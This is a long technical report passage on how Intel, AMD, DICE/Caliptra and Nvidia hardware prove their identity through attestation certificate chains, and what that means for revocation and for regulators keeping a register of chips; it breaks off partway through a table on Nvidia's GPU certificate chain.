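At this point the hospital knows that a trust domain is running on a genuine Intel machine at a known patch level, but it doesn't yet know whether the trust domain contains the right software. The library leaves that check to the hospital, which has to compare the trust domain's measurements with the values it expects and confirm the nonce. The hospital also has to make sure that debugging is off, because a trust domain in debug mode should not receive real secrets.

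### What the status means

The library can return eleven results. Three are final: the signature is invalid, Intel has revoked something in the chain, or an unspecified error has occurred. Of the other eight, one is a plain "OK" and seven require the verifier to make a decision.

"Out of date" means that the machine lacks current patches. "Configuration needed" means that the patches are in place but a hardware setting may still expose the protected software. "Software hardening needed" refers to flaws that only the software inside the trust domain can guard against, so the hospital has to know whether its software does. Another status applies to a trust domain that started before the operator patched the system beneath it. Its secrets may have been exposed before the patch, and the library's guidance is to relaunch it. The other results are combinations of these.

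A strict verifier accepts only "OK", but some verifiers allow a grace period because cloud companies can't patch every server on the day Intel raises the required level. For these verifiers, the library returns the date of the machine's TCB level. If that date is on or after the publication date of a security advisory, the machine has the fix for it.

If a revocation list or TCB file has expired, the library records this in a separate value but does not treat it as an error. A program that checks only the main result could therefore accept a machine based on year-old revocation lists.

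### What needs refreshing, and when

The TCB information, the quoting enclave's published identity and the revocation lists each include a date for the next update. Intel currently sets that date 30 days after the download, so a verifier has to fetch new copies at least every 30 days. A verifier that waits the full 30 days may keep accepting a revoked certificate for almost that long.

The PCK certificate becomes outdated when Intel raises the required TCB level, a process called TCB recovery that Intel aims to carry out twice a year, so it does not need monthly renewal. The operator installs the patches, restarts the server and fetches a new PCK certificate. For a single-socket machine, Intel can compute the new key from its copy of the root key. A multi-socket machine generates additional random platform keys for the new level, so its operator has to register it again by sending Intel a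 new manifest. An update to the TDX module alone does not require this registration.

Multi-socket servers whose operators want a current status therefore contact Intel, directly or through another computer, perhaps twice a year. This contact is a by-product of patching and doesn't give Intel a complete count of these servers, because owners who never attest, or who don't mind an "out of date" result, have no reason to contact Intel.

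Verifiers also depend on Intel to renew its own certificates. The TCB Signing certificate was due to expire on 21 May 2025. Kimura, of the company Datachain, asked on Intel's public forum whether a replacement would arrive in time, because Datachain's system checked every expiry date strictly. An Intel moderator replied that Intel had released a new certificate that day. Intel's software interfaces also change. Scott_R_Intel announced in *Intel PCS API versions 2 and 3* that Intel would retire two old versions of its certificate service on 30 April 2026, six months later than planned. Operators still using them had to change their software to keep receiving data.

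### What Intel runs and what the customer can run

Intel calls this system Data Center Attestation Primitives (DCAP). It combines services that only Intel can provide with open-source software that customers run.

Intel controls the root keys, its certification authorities' signing keys and the registration service. Its Provisioning Certification Service distributes PCK certificates, revocation lists and TCB information. Intel must also sign the PCE, because the processor gives the PCK only to enclaves signed by Intel. Customers may write their own quoting enclave, but verifiers would have to trust its author, and Intel's standard verification library would reject its quotes.

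The customer runs a cache that stores the certificates and lists for a whole data centre. Intel supplies a reference implementation, the Provisioning Certificate Caching Service. Caching is compulsory in production because Intel's terms forbid requesting the data afresh for each attestation. Once the cache is filled, servers can produce quotes and verifiers, whose computers don't need SGX, can check them without an Internet connection until the 30 days run out. In ordinary use, therefore, Intel sees batches of downloads but not who is attesting to whom.

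According to Intel's orientation guide to DCAP, anyone can download the revocation lists and TCB information, but requesting PCK certificates requires a key from a registered account. Intel can therefore associate a machine with the account that fetched its certificate. That account may belong to a cloud company or to whoever handled the paperwork, and not necessarily to the machine's current owner.

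Customers who would rather not run a verifier can pay Intel to check the quotes through a service called Intel Trust Authority, which again makes Intel both the endorser and the verifier.

### From EPID to named machines

Intel's first attestation service for SGX used EPID, a group signature scheme that hides which processor signed. Intel's *An update on 3rd Party Attestation* gives user privacy as the reason. A verifier had to send each quote to Intel for checking, so Intel took part in every attestation.

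Large companies and cloud providers asked to run the checks themselves. In its orientation guide, Intel lists their difficulties: some networks couldn't reach an Internet service at runtime, some organisations did not want to leave trust decisions to an outsider, and peer-to-peer systems worked badly with a single point of verification. Some environments also had requirements that conflicted with the privacy EPID provides. Elsewhere, Intel says the newer scheme can be used to "prevent platform anonymity where it is not permitted".

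The replacement for EPID uses ECDSA, an ordinary elliptic-curve signature algorithm, with a separate certified key for each machine. Third-generation Xeon Scalable processors support only this scheme, according to Intel's support pages. On 2 April 2025, Intel shut down the EPID service and directed its remaining users to DCAP or Trust Authority.

Every quote now includes a PCK certificate, which contains a PPID, so services can link quotes from the same server. The designers of the TPM tried to prevent this kind of linking on personal computers. A machine does encrypt its PPID when it requests a certificate, and Intel writes that it controls which enclaves may start partly to stop abuse of the PPID where privacy matters. Neither measure hides the PPID from someone who has received a quote. A hospital that rents two trust domains can tell from their certificates whether both are running on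 the same server. If a later quote had a different PPID, the hospital would know that the cloud company had moved one of them or reset the server's keys.

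## How does an AMD server processor prove its identity?

AMD's counterpart to Intel's trust domains is SEV-SNP (Secure Encrypted Virtualization with Secure Nested Paging). It protects a customer's virtual machine from the hypervisor, the software that runs many virtual machines on one server. The processor encrypts each protected machine's memory with a key that the hypervisor never gets, and it detects attempts to swap memory contents or replay old ones. The processor can also sign a report on what the virtual machine contained when it started. AMD introduced SEV-SNP with its EPYC 7003 server processors, code-named Milan. AMD's Instinct AI accelerators are outside this certificate chain.

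The AMD Secure Processor, a small ARM core on the same silicon as the main cores, does the signing. It starts before the main cores and runs its own firmware (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, *AMD SEV-SNP*, 2026). Even a hypervisor with full privileges cannot read its internal state.

### The three certificates

AMD's *Versioned Chip Endorsement Key (VCEK) Certificate and KDS Interface Specification* (2025) sets out the chain:

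| Certificate | Signer | Valid for | Covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMD Root Key (ARK) | Itself | 25 years | One processor family |
| AMD SEV Key (ASK) | ARK | 25 years | One processor family |
| Versioned Chip Endorsement Key (VCEK) | ASK | 7 years | One chip at one set of firmware versions |

Each family has its own root. A verifier that handles Milan and the two generations after it, Genoa and Turin, needs trusted copies of three root certificates. (A fourth family, Siena, uses Genoa's.)

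The VCEK signs attestation reports itself. Intel's PCK only vouches for a separate attestation key, so AMD's chain is one link shorter.

### One chip, many keys

Before SEV-SNP, AMD's processors signed reports with a fixed key, the Chip Endorsement Key (CEK). An attacker could load old, vulnerable firmware, extract the CEK and forge reports for any firmware version. No update could fix this, because the key never changed. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (Shen and Qin, 2026) describes how AMD made the replacement key depend on the firmware.

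Each chip has a secret 256-bit root seed, *S*, in its fuses. The first code that runs is a permanent part of the chip. It hashes *S* repeatedly, and the number of repetitions depends on the security version *v* of the next piece of firmware, a number from 0 to 255:

T(*v*) = H²⁵⁵⁻ᵛ(*S*)

Here H is a hash function and the exponent is the number of times the code applies it. The code then puts a run of zeros in front of T(*v*) and hashes the result once more to get the seed for the next layer. That layer does the same with its own seed and the version of the layer after it, and so on up to the microcode. The VCEK comes from the final seed.

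Suppose AMD fixes a flaw in the first layer of firmware and raises its version from 5 to 6. The old firmware's value is *S* hashed 250 times, and the new firmware's is *S* hashed 249 times. The new firmware can apply H once more to get the old value, but the old firmware cannot feasibly reverse H to get the new one. The permanent code also locks the root seed and erases the values for newer versions before it starts the next layer.

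A chip can therefore compute the VCEK for its current firmware and for any older version. According to AMD's *SEV Secure Nested Paging Firmware ABI Specification* (2025), an operator can install new firmware but keep signing with the previous VCEK until customers have fetched the new certificates. During that time, as with Intel, a patched server can look unpatched. A server running older firmware can look patched only if its root seed has leaked. Shen and Qin extracted this seed from Milan processors using software alone.

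A certificate request for a Milan or Genoa chip can specify any of 128 versions for each of three firmware components and 256 for the microcode. Each chip therefore has about 537 million possible keys, of which it will use a handful over its life.

### The hardware ID

The hardware ID stays the same through all of these updates. It appears in every VCEK certificate and, as the "chip ID", in attestation reports. A register of hardware IDs would therefore not go out of date whenever an operator patched a server, as a register of public keys would.

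On Milan and Genoa, the ID is 64 bytes. Shen and Qin identify it as the public key of the old CEK, which AMD kept in the chip so that older kinds of protected virtual machine would still work. From Turin onwards, the ID is an 8-byte random number that AMD calls the Public Serial Number. If AMD sold ten million Turin processors, the chance that any two had the same ID would be about one in 370,000.

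### What anyone with a hardware ID can obtain

AMD distributes certificates through an Internet service, the Key Distribution Service (KDS). On its wiki, the IETF, the Internet standards body, works through a request from April 2025 for a real Milan chip. With the middle of the 128-character hardware ID left out, the request is:

```
GET vcek/v1/Milan/3ac3fe21…8b006b5d
```

The request includes no password or account. It also omits the firmware versions, so the service treats them as zero. To get the certificate for a server's actual firmware, the requester adds the versions of the bootloader, the Secure Processor's operating system, the SEV-SNP firmware and the microcode to the end of the request, for example `?blSPL=3&teeSPL=0&snpSPL=10&ucodeSPL=169`.

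The service returned a 1,350-byte certificate with these contents:

| Field | Value in the example |
|---|---|
| Serial number | 0 |
| Issuer | SEV-Milan (the ASK for Milan) |
| Subject | SEV-VCEK (the same for every chip) |
| Validity | 15 April 2025 to 15 April 2032 |
| Public key | A 384-bit elliptic-curve key |
| Product name | Milan-B0 |
| Firmware versions | Those in the request |
| Hardware ID | The chip's 64 bytes |

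The certificate doesn't identify the chip's owner or location. Its start date doesn't indicate the chip's age, because AMD makes each certificate on request and backdates it by one day in case a customer's clock runs slow. The requester also chooses the firmware versions listed, so only a fresh signature made with the matching VCEK, not the certificate itself, shows that the chip has run them.

Even the product name in the certificate has been unreliable. An EPYC processor combines several pieces of silicon, and the developer deeglaze found that AMD had taken the name from the input/output chip instead of the chip that does the computing. As of June 2024, AMD had not corrected this, and verification software needed a setting to skip the product name comparison. AMD's signature shows that the name came from AMD, but not that it is correct.

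The KDS has no function for listing chips. It returns an error for a hardware ID that doesn't exist, so someone who has an ID can confirm that AMD made a chip with that ID, but finding IDs by guessing is impractical. If there were ten million Turin processors, finding one would take nearly two trillion guesses on average.

AMD does not store the certificates, but it can produce one for any chip at any combination of versions without contacting the chip. It cannot have collected half a billion public keys from each processor at the factory, so it must keep a copy of each chip's seed or of an equivalent secret. Those copies amount to a manufacturer's register of every processor in the scheme. They would also let AMD compute a chip's private key, as Intel can for single-socket machines.

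The same ability lets customers request and store certificates for firmware that AMD has not yet released, so they can install a security fix on the day it comes out. It is unclear how far ahead they can go, because one passage of AMD's specification permits any version within the legal range, while its list of errors includes requesting any version above the latest one.

### Checking a report

When the hospital from the earlier examples rents an AMD-based virtual machine and sends a nonce, it gets back a report signed with the VCEK. It uses the chip ID and firmware versions in the report to get the matching VCEK certificate. The hospital makes the usual checks on the chain, signature, nonce and measurement, and also confirms that the certificate's hardware ID and firmware versions match the report's.

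A cloud company can store the certificates on the server and send them with each report, so whoever checks the report need not get them directly from AMD. Dewey and Gonzalez Villalobos (2023) show how to do this in *SEV-SNP Platform Attestation Using VirTEE/SEV*, AMD's guide to one open-source library. AMD may then see only one request per chip and firmware version, and none of the later checks. That request may also come from outside the server's own network. Anjuna's *Verifying AMD SEV-SNP attestation in an air-gapped environment* describes a procedure for servers without Internet access, in which a connected computer fetches the certificates and the operator copies them to the server.

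### Can AMD revoke a single chip?

Cooper and colleagues' rules for X.509 require an issuer to give each certificate a different, positive serial number, but AMD gives every VCEK certificate the number zero. A standard revocation list identifies a certificate by its issuer and serial number. Every Milan processor's VCEK certificate has the same issuer, the Milan ASK, and the same serial number. If AMD listed that pair, verifiers would reject every Milan processor at every firmware version, so AMD cannot use such a list to revoke a single chip.

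AMD does not seem to have intended its revocation lists to cover individual chips' certificates. It publishes one list per processor family, and Anjuna's software accepts a list only if the family's ARK signed it. AMD's specification lets the ARK sign revocation lists but lets the ASK sign only certificates. A list normally covers certificates issued by its signer, and the ARK issues certificates for intermediate authorities, not for chips.

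The documentation of *go-sev-guest*, an open-source verification library, supports this reading. When the developers wrote it, AMD's revocation list was empty, and after discussions with AMD they expected it never to contain a VCEK and only very rarely an ASK. Their library skips the revocation check unless the user turns it on, while Anjuna's software rejects a report if the software has no current list.

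AMD could still exclude a chip by refusing to issue new certificates for its hardware ID, but this would work slowly, since existing certificates last seven years and the owner may have stored some for future firmware. AMD could speed this up by revoking the processor family's ASK, certifying a new one and issuing new certificates for every hardware ID except the unwanted one. The chips would not need to change, but every customer with a processor from that family would have to fetch new certificates.

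A simpler option would be a separate list of unwanted hardware IDs. Each VCEK certificate contains the chip's hardware ID, so a verifier could easily check it against the list. A regulator could publish such a list without AMD's help, but it would affect only verifiers that chose to consult it.

### The VLEK, which identifies a cloud provider

Since late 2022, AMD's firmware specification has included an alternative signing key, the Versioned Loaded Endorsement Key (VLEK). A cloud provider first enrols with AMD, which creates a secret seed for each combination of provider and processor family. Setting up a server then takes three steps:

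1. The provider asks AMD for signing material for one machine, giving its chip ID and firmware version.
2. AMD derives the material from the provider's seed by repeated hashing and encrypts it with a key that only that chip can compute.
3. The provider loads the result into the server. The Secure Processor decrypts it and can now sign with the VLEK wherever it would have used the VCEK.

The provider can require its customers' virtual machines to use the VLEK. Otherwise each virtual machine may choose between the two keys.

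AMD's *Versioned Loaded Endorsement Key (VLEK) Certificate Definition* (2023) replaces the hardware ID with a field that names the cloud provider. A separate intermediate authority for each family signs these certificates under the same ARK, and their serial number is also zero. All of a provider's servers from one family with the same firmware versions share a VLEK, so a customer can verify that a report came from a genuine AMD processor in that provider's fleet, but not which one produced it. *CoRIM profile for AMD SEV-SNP attestation report* (Glaze, 2024) accordingly defines two classes of attestation, one by chip and one by cloud provider.

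Asad and colleagues write that some cloud providers don't want reports to identify individual chips. A plausible commercial reason is that a customer who collected hardware IDs could estimate the size of the provider's fleet. A plausible security reason is that an attacker who wanted to spy on a particular company could rent virtual machines until one had the same hardware ID as the target's. But sharing a VLEK between servers means that a thief who extracted it from one could forge reports in the name of all the others.

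The VLEK helps AMD trace chips, although it makes them harder for customers to trace. Anyone who knows a chip's hardware ID can request its ordinary certificate, so such a request is weak evidence of who has the chip. A VLEK request comes from an enrolled cloud provider, which identifies itself and the chip it wants to use, and must ask again when it moves to newer firmware. If AMD keeps these requests, it has a list linking individual processors to the cloud companies operating them, which is much closer to what a regulator would want. The list would omit owners who use only the VCEK or never attest, and it would not give the servers' locations.

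### Masking the chip ID

A server's operator can also change what the reports contain. One firmware setting replaces the chip ID with zeros, but this alone hides little, because a verifier still needs the VCEK certificate, which includes the hardware ID. Glaze's profile allows the verifier to take the ID from there. Withholding the certificate would not fully hide the chip either, since anyone with a report can use its elliptic-curve signature to compute a short list of public keys that could match the signature, and the true key would recur across reports.

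A second setting, chip key masking, stops the Secure Processor from using the VCEK. Reports then have zeros in place of a signature, so a verifier cannot rely on anything in them.

| Setting | What a customer can identify | What AMD can learn from requests |
|---|---|---|
| VCEK | The chip | That someone wanted a certificate for the chip |
| VCEK, chip ID masked | The chip, through its certificate | The same |
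| VLEK, chip ID masked | The cloud provider | Which provider wanted to use the chip |
| Chip key masked | Nothing verifiable | Nothing, if nobody requests a certificate |

Whoever runs the hypervisor controls both masks. A smuggler could therefore use them to stop a server from identifying itself, but not to make it pass for another server. An inspector who required a VCEK signature would notice that it was missing.

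### Differences from Intel's design

Unlike AMD, Intel requires owners of multi-socket machines to register them before the machines can attest, and requires anyone requesting a PCK certificate to have an account. The owner of a multi-socket Intel server can give it a new public identity from a menu, while AMD's hardware ID belongs to the chip and has no such reset. Intel has also shut down EPID, its anonymous scheme, whereas AMD added the VLEK. For a regulator who wants to act against particular machines, revocation may be the most important difference. In November 2025 Intel updated its revocation lists so that verifiers would reject reports from a bot that researchers had built to forge attestations with a genuine Intel key. AMD could not have used its lists to single out one chip.

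## How do DICE and Caliptra build an identity in layers?

DICE, the Device Identifier Composition Engine, is a method for giving a device a new secret for each layer of software it starts. As in AMD's processors, each signing key depends on the firmware and on a secret in the hardware. AMD uses the firmware's version number, while DICE uses a hash of the code, so any change to the code produces a different key.

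The Trusted Computing Group published a version of DICE in 2018, and its *Hardware Requirements for a Device Identifier Composition Engine* (2024) sets out the current process. A DICE device needs a secret and a way to hide it from everything except the first step of start-up. It doesn't need a separate security processor like a TPM, so the scheme suits network cards and storage drives as well as large processors.

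### The derivation, step by step

The factory first gives the chip a random number, the unique device secret (UDS). Each start-up then runs as follows:

1. The DICE engine, which is circuitry or trusted code, runs before any other software. Only the engine can read the UDS.
2. The engine hashes the first measured code, *L*₀, and combines the hash with the UDS to get a secret, *S*₀. The Trusted Computing Group calls this result the compound device identifier.
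3. The engine locks the UDS until the next restart and starts *L*₀, which receives *S*₀.
4. *L*₀ computes a key pair, *K*₀, from *S*₀. It hashes the next layer, *L*₁, and uses the hash and *S*₀ to compute a secret, *S*₁, and a key pair, *K*₁.
5. *L*₀ signs a certificate for *K*₁ that includes the hash of *L*₁. It erases *S*₀ and the private half of *K*₀, then starts *L*₁, which receives *S*₁.
6. *L*₁ does the same for *L*₂, and so on up to the last layer.

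With H as a hash function and KDF as a key derivation function, the secrets are

*S*₀ = KDF(UDS, H(*L*₀))

*S*ₙ = KDF(*S*ₙ₋₁, H(*L*ₙ)) for *n* ≥ 1

and each key pair is *K*ₙ = KeyGen(*S*ₙ), where KeyGen always gives the same pair for the same secret. The manufacturer certifies *K*₀ in the factory. The device signs all the certificates above that one itself.

The Trusted Computing Group allows manufacturers to update the engine, but these updates do not change the compound device identifier, so a verifier has to accept them without proof.

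### Which keys change after an update

For example, a device might have three layers: permanent start-up code (*L*₀), a bootloader (*L*₁) and runtime firmware (*L*₂), which runs while the device is in use. The device signs its attestation reports with *K*₂.

| Updated layer | *K*₀ | *K*₁ | *K*₂ | Who signs the new certificates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runtime firmware | Same | Same | New | The bootloader, with *K*₁ |
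| Bootloader | Same | New | New | The start-up code for *K*₁, then the bootloader for *K*₂ |
| Start-up code, if the maker can change it | New | New | New | The manufacturer for *K*₀, then the device for the rest |

The first two updates require no contact with the manufacturer, whereas an Intel or AMD server needs a new certificate from its maker when its key changes.

Suppose a thief exploits a flaw in version 5 of the bootloader and copies *S*₁. He can then compute *S*₂ for any runtime firmware and forge its reports. After the owner installs version 6 and restarts the device, the bootloader receives a different *S*₁ that the thief cannot compute. Embedded Computing Design's *DICE offers enhanced security and unique device identification* notes that patching the code automatically re-keys the device.

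The thief still has the old key, though, and the signature on its certificate still verifies. The certificate contains the hash of version 5, so a verifier will reject it only if its policy rejects version 5.

Patched Intel and AMD processors can still compute their older keys, but in a DICE device, version 6 of the bootloader cannot compute version 5's key, because *L*₀ erased *S*₀ before the bootloader started. If the owner reinstalls version 5, however, the device can compute the old keys again, and the old certificates work again. The Open Compute Project, an industry group that shares designs for data-centre hardware, calls the loss of a key through an update "certificate deactivation" and warns that it is not revocation. To withdraw a certificate permanently, an issuer still needs a mechanism such as a revocation list.

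A register of devices should therefore record *K*₀, which stays the same only if *L*₀ never changes. Most designers put *L*₀ in read-only memory for this reason, but this means nobody can fix a flaw in it after manufacture.

### A real chain: Nvidia's BlueField-3

BlueField-3 is a data processing unit, a network card with its own processors that takes over networking, storage and security work from a server's main processor. It uses DICE, and its chain has six levels, which NVIDIA's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* describes:

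| Level | Where the certificate comes from | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | The BlueField-3 firmware image | Nvidia's signing authorities |
| 4 | The factory, which stores it in write-protected memory | The identity of one card |
| 5 | The card, at each start-up | A hash of the hardware configuration and the first changeable firmware |
| 6 | The card, at each start-up | A hash of the runtime firmware |

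The first three certificates come with the firmware, so they cannot be specific to one card. The fourth links the card to Nvidia. The card keeps the last two only in volatile memory, which is erased when the power goes off, so it makes them again when it restarts. The key in the sixth certificate signs the card's measurements.

A verifier requests the chain through SPDM (Security Protocol and Data Model), a standard protocol that components use to send their certificates and signed measurements. The card returns all six certificates from slot 0, the first of several certificate slots. Customers can store their own chains in other slots.

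Updating the runtime firmware changes the sixth certificate, while the first five can stay the same. Updating the first changeable firmware changes the fifth and sixth, so someone keeping a list of BlueField-3 cards would record the key in the fourth.

The BlueField-3 card departs from the standard in one detail, the object identifier it uses for its firmware hashes. Every extension in an X.509 certificate begins with an object identifier, a registered number that software uses to interpret the data that follows. The card uses 2.23.133.5.4.1. Nvidia acknowledges that the Trusted Computing Group's registry reserves that number for a different structure, TCBINFO, which describes the trusted computing base in more detail. The card follows an earlier draft, revision 0.93 of the group's document on DICE attestation.

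The signatures are unaffected, but the certificate uses a structure that differs from the one in the registry. A program that follows the registry would probably reject the certificate or fail to read the hashes unless its developers had added a special case for BlueField-3. An authority that wanted one program to check every vendor's hardware would have to find and handle each such exception.

### What Caliptra is

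Caliptra is an open-source hardware root of trust that builds a DICE identity. It is a block of circuitry with its own firmware, which chipmakers include in larger chips such as CPUs, GPUs and storage controllers. AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia founded the project in 2022. It joined CHIPS Alliance, a Linux Foundation project for open hardware designs, that December (CHIPS Alliance, 2022). The Open Compute Project publishes the major versions of the specification.

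Microsoft's hardware architect Bryan Kelly gave the size of each part at the Hot Chips conference. These are some of the main ones in Kelly (2025), in *Azure Secure Hardware Architecture*:

| Part | Logic gates | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Adams Bridge | 521,000 | Cryptography meant to resist quantum computers |
| Elliptic-curve engine | 270,000 | Ordinary signatures |
| RISC-V processor | 118,000 | Runs Caliptra's own code |
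| Hash and HMAC engines | 103,000 | Measurements and key derivation |
| Key vault | 85,000 | Holds secrets that firmware can use but not read |
| De-obfuscation engine | 15,000 | Decrypts the device secret at start-up |

The whole Caliptra block has about 1.64 million gates. CHIPS Alliance (2024), in a specification revised in July 2025, puts its area at about a quarter of a square millimetre and the time to start up and generate a DICE chain at under 200 milliseconds. A large data-centre GPU covers around 800 square millimetres, so Caliptra's area is a poor reason to leave it out.

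How much Caliptra checks depends on its mode. In passive mode, the only mode in the 1.x versions, the larger chip's start-up code sends measurements to Caliptra, which stores and signs them. Caliptra cannot report anything that this code leaves out. It can hold up to eight measurements before its runtime firmware starts, and a chip that exceeds this limit must switch off attestation until the next full restart. In subsystem mode, introduced in version 2.0, Caliptra also authenticates the larger chip's firmware before that firmware runs.

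### Caliptra's keys in order

The names of the first two keys come from IEEE 802.1AR, the standard behind the IDevID that server makers put in TPMs.

| Key | What goes into it | Who certifies it | When it changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial device identity (IDevID) | The device secret | The chip vendor | Never, in the current design |
| Local device identity (LDevID) | The above, plus randomness that the owner can add | The IDevID | When the owner adds randomness |
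| First mutable code alias | The above, plus the first changeable code, the security state and the owner's firmware-signing keys | The LDevID | When any of these changes |
| Runtime alias | The above, plus the runtime firmware | The first mutable code alias | When the runtime firmware or anything above changes |

The security state includes whether the chip is unlocked for debugging. A chip in a debug mode that exposes customers' data therefore has different keys, and its certificates show that it is in that mode. Below the runtime alias, Caliptra can derive further keys for other parts of the chip, such as the component that answers SPDM requests.

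The abbreviation "FMC" means "first measured code" in the Trusted Computing Group's hardware specification (*L*₀ in the example above), but "first mutable code" in Caliptra, where it is the first layer that an update can change. The Open Compute Project explains that Caliptra's first measured code is its read-only memory, which controls the IDevID. The IDevID therefore survives every firmware update.

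The vendor gives the IDevID certificate an end date in the year 9999. The certificate's serial number comes from a hash of the public key, so different chips get different numbers. A vendor could therefore put one chip's certificate on an ordinary revocation list, which AMD can't do with its VCEK certificates. CHIPS Alliance also recommends that vendors run an online status service for IDevID certificates.

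This identity may not remain permanent. Karabulut and Mhatre of Microsoft prepared a talk for the Open Compute Project's October 2026 summit on refreshing a chip's certificate chain from secrets inside the chip. Each refresh would give the chip a "cryptographically isolated identity", according to the programme CHIPS Alliance (2026) published. If chipmakers adopt the idea, a register would need a record of each refresh, signed with the old identity or confirmed by the vendor, to avoid counting one chip twice.

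### Why the owner adds randomness

Suppose a factory employee copies a chip's device secret before a cloud company receives and installs the chip. He can then compute the IDevID on a laptop, sign certificates for a whole set of false keys beneath it, and produce reports that appear to come from the chip. The certificate chain for those reports would still end at the vendor's genuine root.

Caliptra addresses this with field entropy, up to 32 bytes of randomness that the owner writes into one-time fuses after taking delivery. At the next restart, the chip computes a new LDevID from the device secret and these bytes. The employee has the device secret but not the field entropy, so he cannot compute the new key.

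A thief who has stolen the IDevID can still use it to certify an LDevID he created. The protection works only if the cloud company records the genuine LDevID when it installs the chip and later rejects any other, even one certified by the IDevID. CHIPS Alliance adds that the company cannot rely on the IDevID alone during installation, because the thief may already have it. The company must also make sure that no impostor is answering remotely in the chip's place, which it could do by having a technician connect to the chip directly.

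Field entropy has other limits:

- It does not help if someone reads the fuses after the owner has written to them, for instance while the chip is away for repair.
- The fuses are in short supply. A second-hand buyer may find them all used, although the chip's identity still works.
- LDevID certificates do not support revocation, so an owner has to keep a list of acceptable ones or revoke an authority higher up.

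Adding randomness is optional. If the owner leaves the fuses blank, the LDevID is no weaker than the IDevID, but it gives no protection against a stolen device secret.

Only those with the list of genuine LDevIDs benefit. A regulator with only the vendor's root certificate would accept the factory employee's forgery. The regulator could collect LDevIDs from owners, but would then depend on the owners to report the right keys.

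### What is open and what the vendor keeps

Anyone may inspect Caliptra's circuit design, firmware and tests, and build the block into a chip under the Apache 2.0 licence. Microsoft hired the security firm NCC Group to examine version 0.9 in August and September 2023, and NCC Group published its *Public Report* (2023) that October.

Caliptra's founders keep control of the project. CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra* (2025), a presentation for chip designers, says that a committee of the four founding companies settles major technical issues by a three-quarters vote and decides who may use the Caliptra trademark.

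Caliptra's design is open, but each chip vendor runs its own provisioning authority, which signs the IDevID certificates at the factory. There is no shared Caliptra root.

Caliptra 2.0 offers two ways to create the device secret. The chip can generate 512 random bits itself, or equipment outside the chip can generate them and write them to the fuses. With the first method, the vendor doesn't need a copy of the secret, so it could certify the chip without being able to compute its private key. AMD can compute its chips' private keys, and Intel can do so for single-socket machines. With the second method, a copy of the secret might survive outside the chip, as with an injected TPM seed.

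The factory then obtains a certificate request containing the IDevID's public key from the chip and sends it to the vendor's certificate authority to sign. In version 1.0, an attacker between the chip and the authority could replace the request with one containing the attacker's own public key and receive a genuine certificate for that key. Version 2.0 adds an authentication code to the request so that the authority can detect a substitute.

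CHIPS Alliance leaves it to the vendor to guard against several other dangers. Someone at the factory might write the same secret to several chips, which would make them indistinguishable. Someone might also misuse the key that encrypts the stored secrets. The specification does not cover factory security or the physical defences of the finished chip.

A flaw disclosed in 2026 involved another service that vendors control, the one that signs debug tokens. Chipmakers sometimes unlock a finished chip for debugging, using a signed token meant only for that device. According to NIST's *CVE-2026-11836 Detail*, Caliptra in subsystem mode did not check the token thoroughly enough, so an attacker with access to the chipmaker's signing service could use a token issued for one device to unlock another with the same debug key. Open code makes such errors easier for outsiders to find, but it doesn't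 show them who can use the signing service.

A buyer cannot tell from a signature whether the silicon matches the published design. An IDevID certificate shows that the vendor vouched for a key, but the buyer has to trust the vendor's claim that a faithful copy of Caliptra holds that key. An open design alone therefore does not make the identity independent of the vendor. Operators can issue their own certificates for the chip's keys, but they still need some reason to believe that the chip was genuine when they issued them.

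### Versions and products

Caliptra 1.0 came out in early 2024 and covered identity, measurement and attestation. Version 2.0 followed in 2025 with quantum-resistant signatures and subsystem mode. CHIPS Alliance (2025) announced the circuit design for version 2.1 on 15 October 2025, with quantum-resistant key exchange and a system for managing storage drives' encryption keys. Version 2.1 was the newest in CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra releases* as of May 2026. The October 2026 summit programme included talks on version 2.2, which adds a USB connection for loading firmware, but did not describe it as released.

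Chipmakers have said much less about which products contain Caliptra. CHIPS Alliance's specification describes Caliptra as a firm commitment for AMD's server chips and for the chips Google and Microsoft design for their own clouds, but names no models. *Caliptra 2.1* (Bryankel, 2025), Microsoft's announcement of that version, refers to "broad adoption" since version 1.0 but also names no products.

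Axiado, which makes chips that control and secure servers, gives the clearest statement from a chipmaker about using Caliptra. It offers Caliptra 1.0 as an option in its Trusted Control/Compute Unit family. In chips with that option, Caliptra measures the firmware of Axiado's own security block before the block runs it.

ServeTheHome, a trade publication, reported from the 2025 Computex fair that ASPEED's AST2700 includes Caliptra. The AST2700 is a baseboard management controller, a small computer that operators use to monitor and restart a server. ASPEED's controllers are in a large share of the world's servers, so this could put Caliptra in AI servers whose GPUs do not have it. In those servers, Caliptra's signature would identify the controller, not the GPUs.

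AMD's "Venice" server processors may contain it too. StorageReview's *AMD 6th Gen EPYC Venice*, from July 2026, mentions an enhanced root of trust with quantum-resistant algorithms. This is consistent with AMD's commitment but doesn't confirm that Venice fulfills it. Venice also has a feature called Device Provenance, an attestable manufacturing history that could interest a regulator regardless of which root of trust signs it.

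No chipmaker seems to have confirmed that any of its AI accelerators contains Caliptra. Nvidia helped found the project, but its current data-centre GPUs prove their identity with Nvidia's own certificate chain.

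## How does an Nvidia data-centre GPU prove its identity?

Each Nvidia data-centre GPU from the Hopper generation onwards has a unique secret key and an Nvidia-signed certificate for that key. Hopper, which includes the H100 and H200, was also the first generation with Nvidia's confidential computing mode. In this mode, a GPU works as an extension of a protected virtual machine on an Intel or AMD server processor, and the two encrypt the data they exchange. A customer who rents such a machine has to check the processor's report as well as the GPU's, because the software that controls the GPU runs on the processor.

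The certificates belong to NVIDIA Device Identity Services (NDIS), Nvidia's certification system for its own hardware. Nvidia publishes verification software and general descriptions, but little about what happens inside the chip. Much of the detail comes from researchers at IBM and Ohio State University. For *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (Gu, Stephen et al., 2025), they modified Nvidia's open-source driver to observe its exchanges with an H100, then filled the gaps from patents, talks and forum posts. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez et al., 2026) revises parts of that account.

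### The identity key and the five certificates

During manufacture, Nvidia permanently burns a device identity key into fuses in the GPU. The GPU signs its reports with a separate attestation key, which it derives at startup from its fused secret and measurements of its firmware, much as a DICE device does. It uses the device identity key to sign a certificate for the attestation key.

The complete chain has five certificates:

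| Certificate | Signer | Where the verifier gets it | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Root | Itself | The driver, but the verifier replaces it | All the GPUs below it |
| Model | Root | The driver | Apparently one GPU model |
| Provisioner | Model authority | The driver | The authority that certifies individual GPUs |
| Device identity | Provisioner | The GPU | One GPU |
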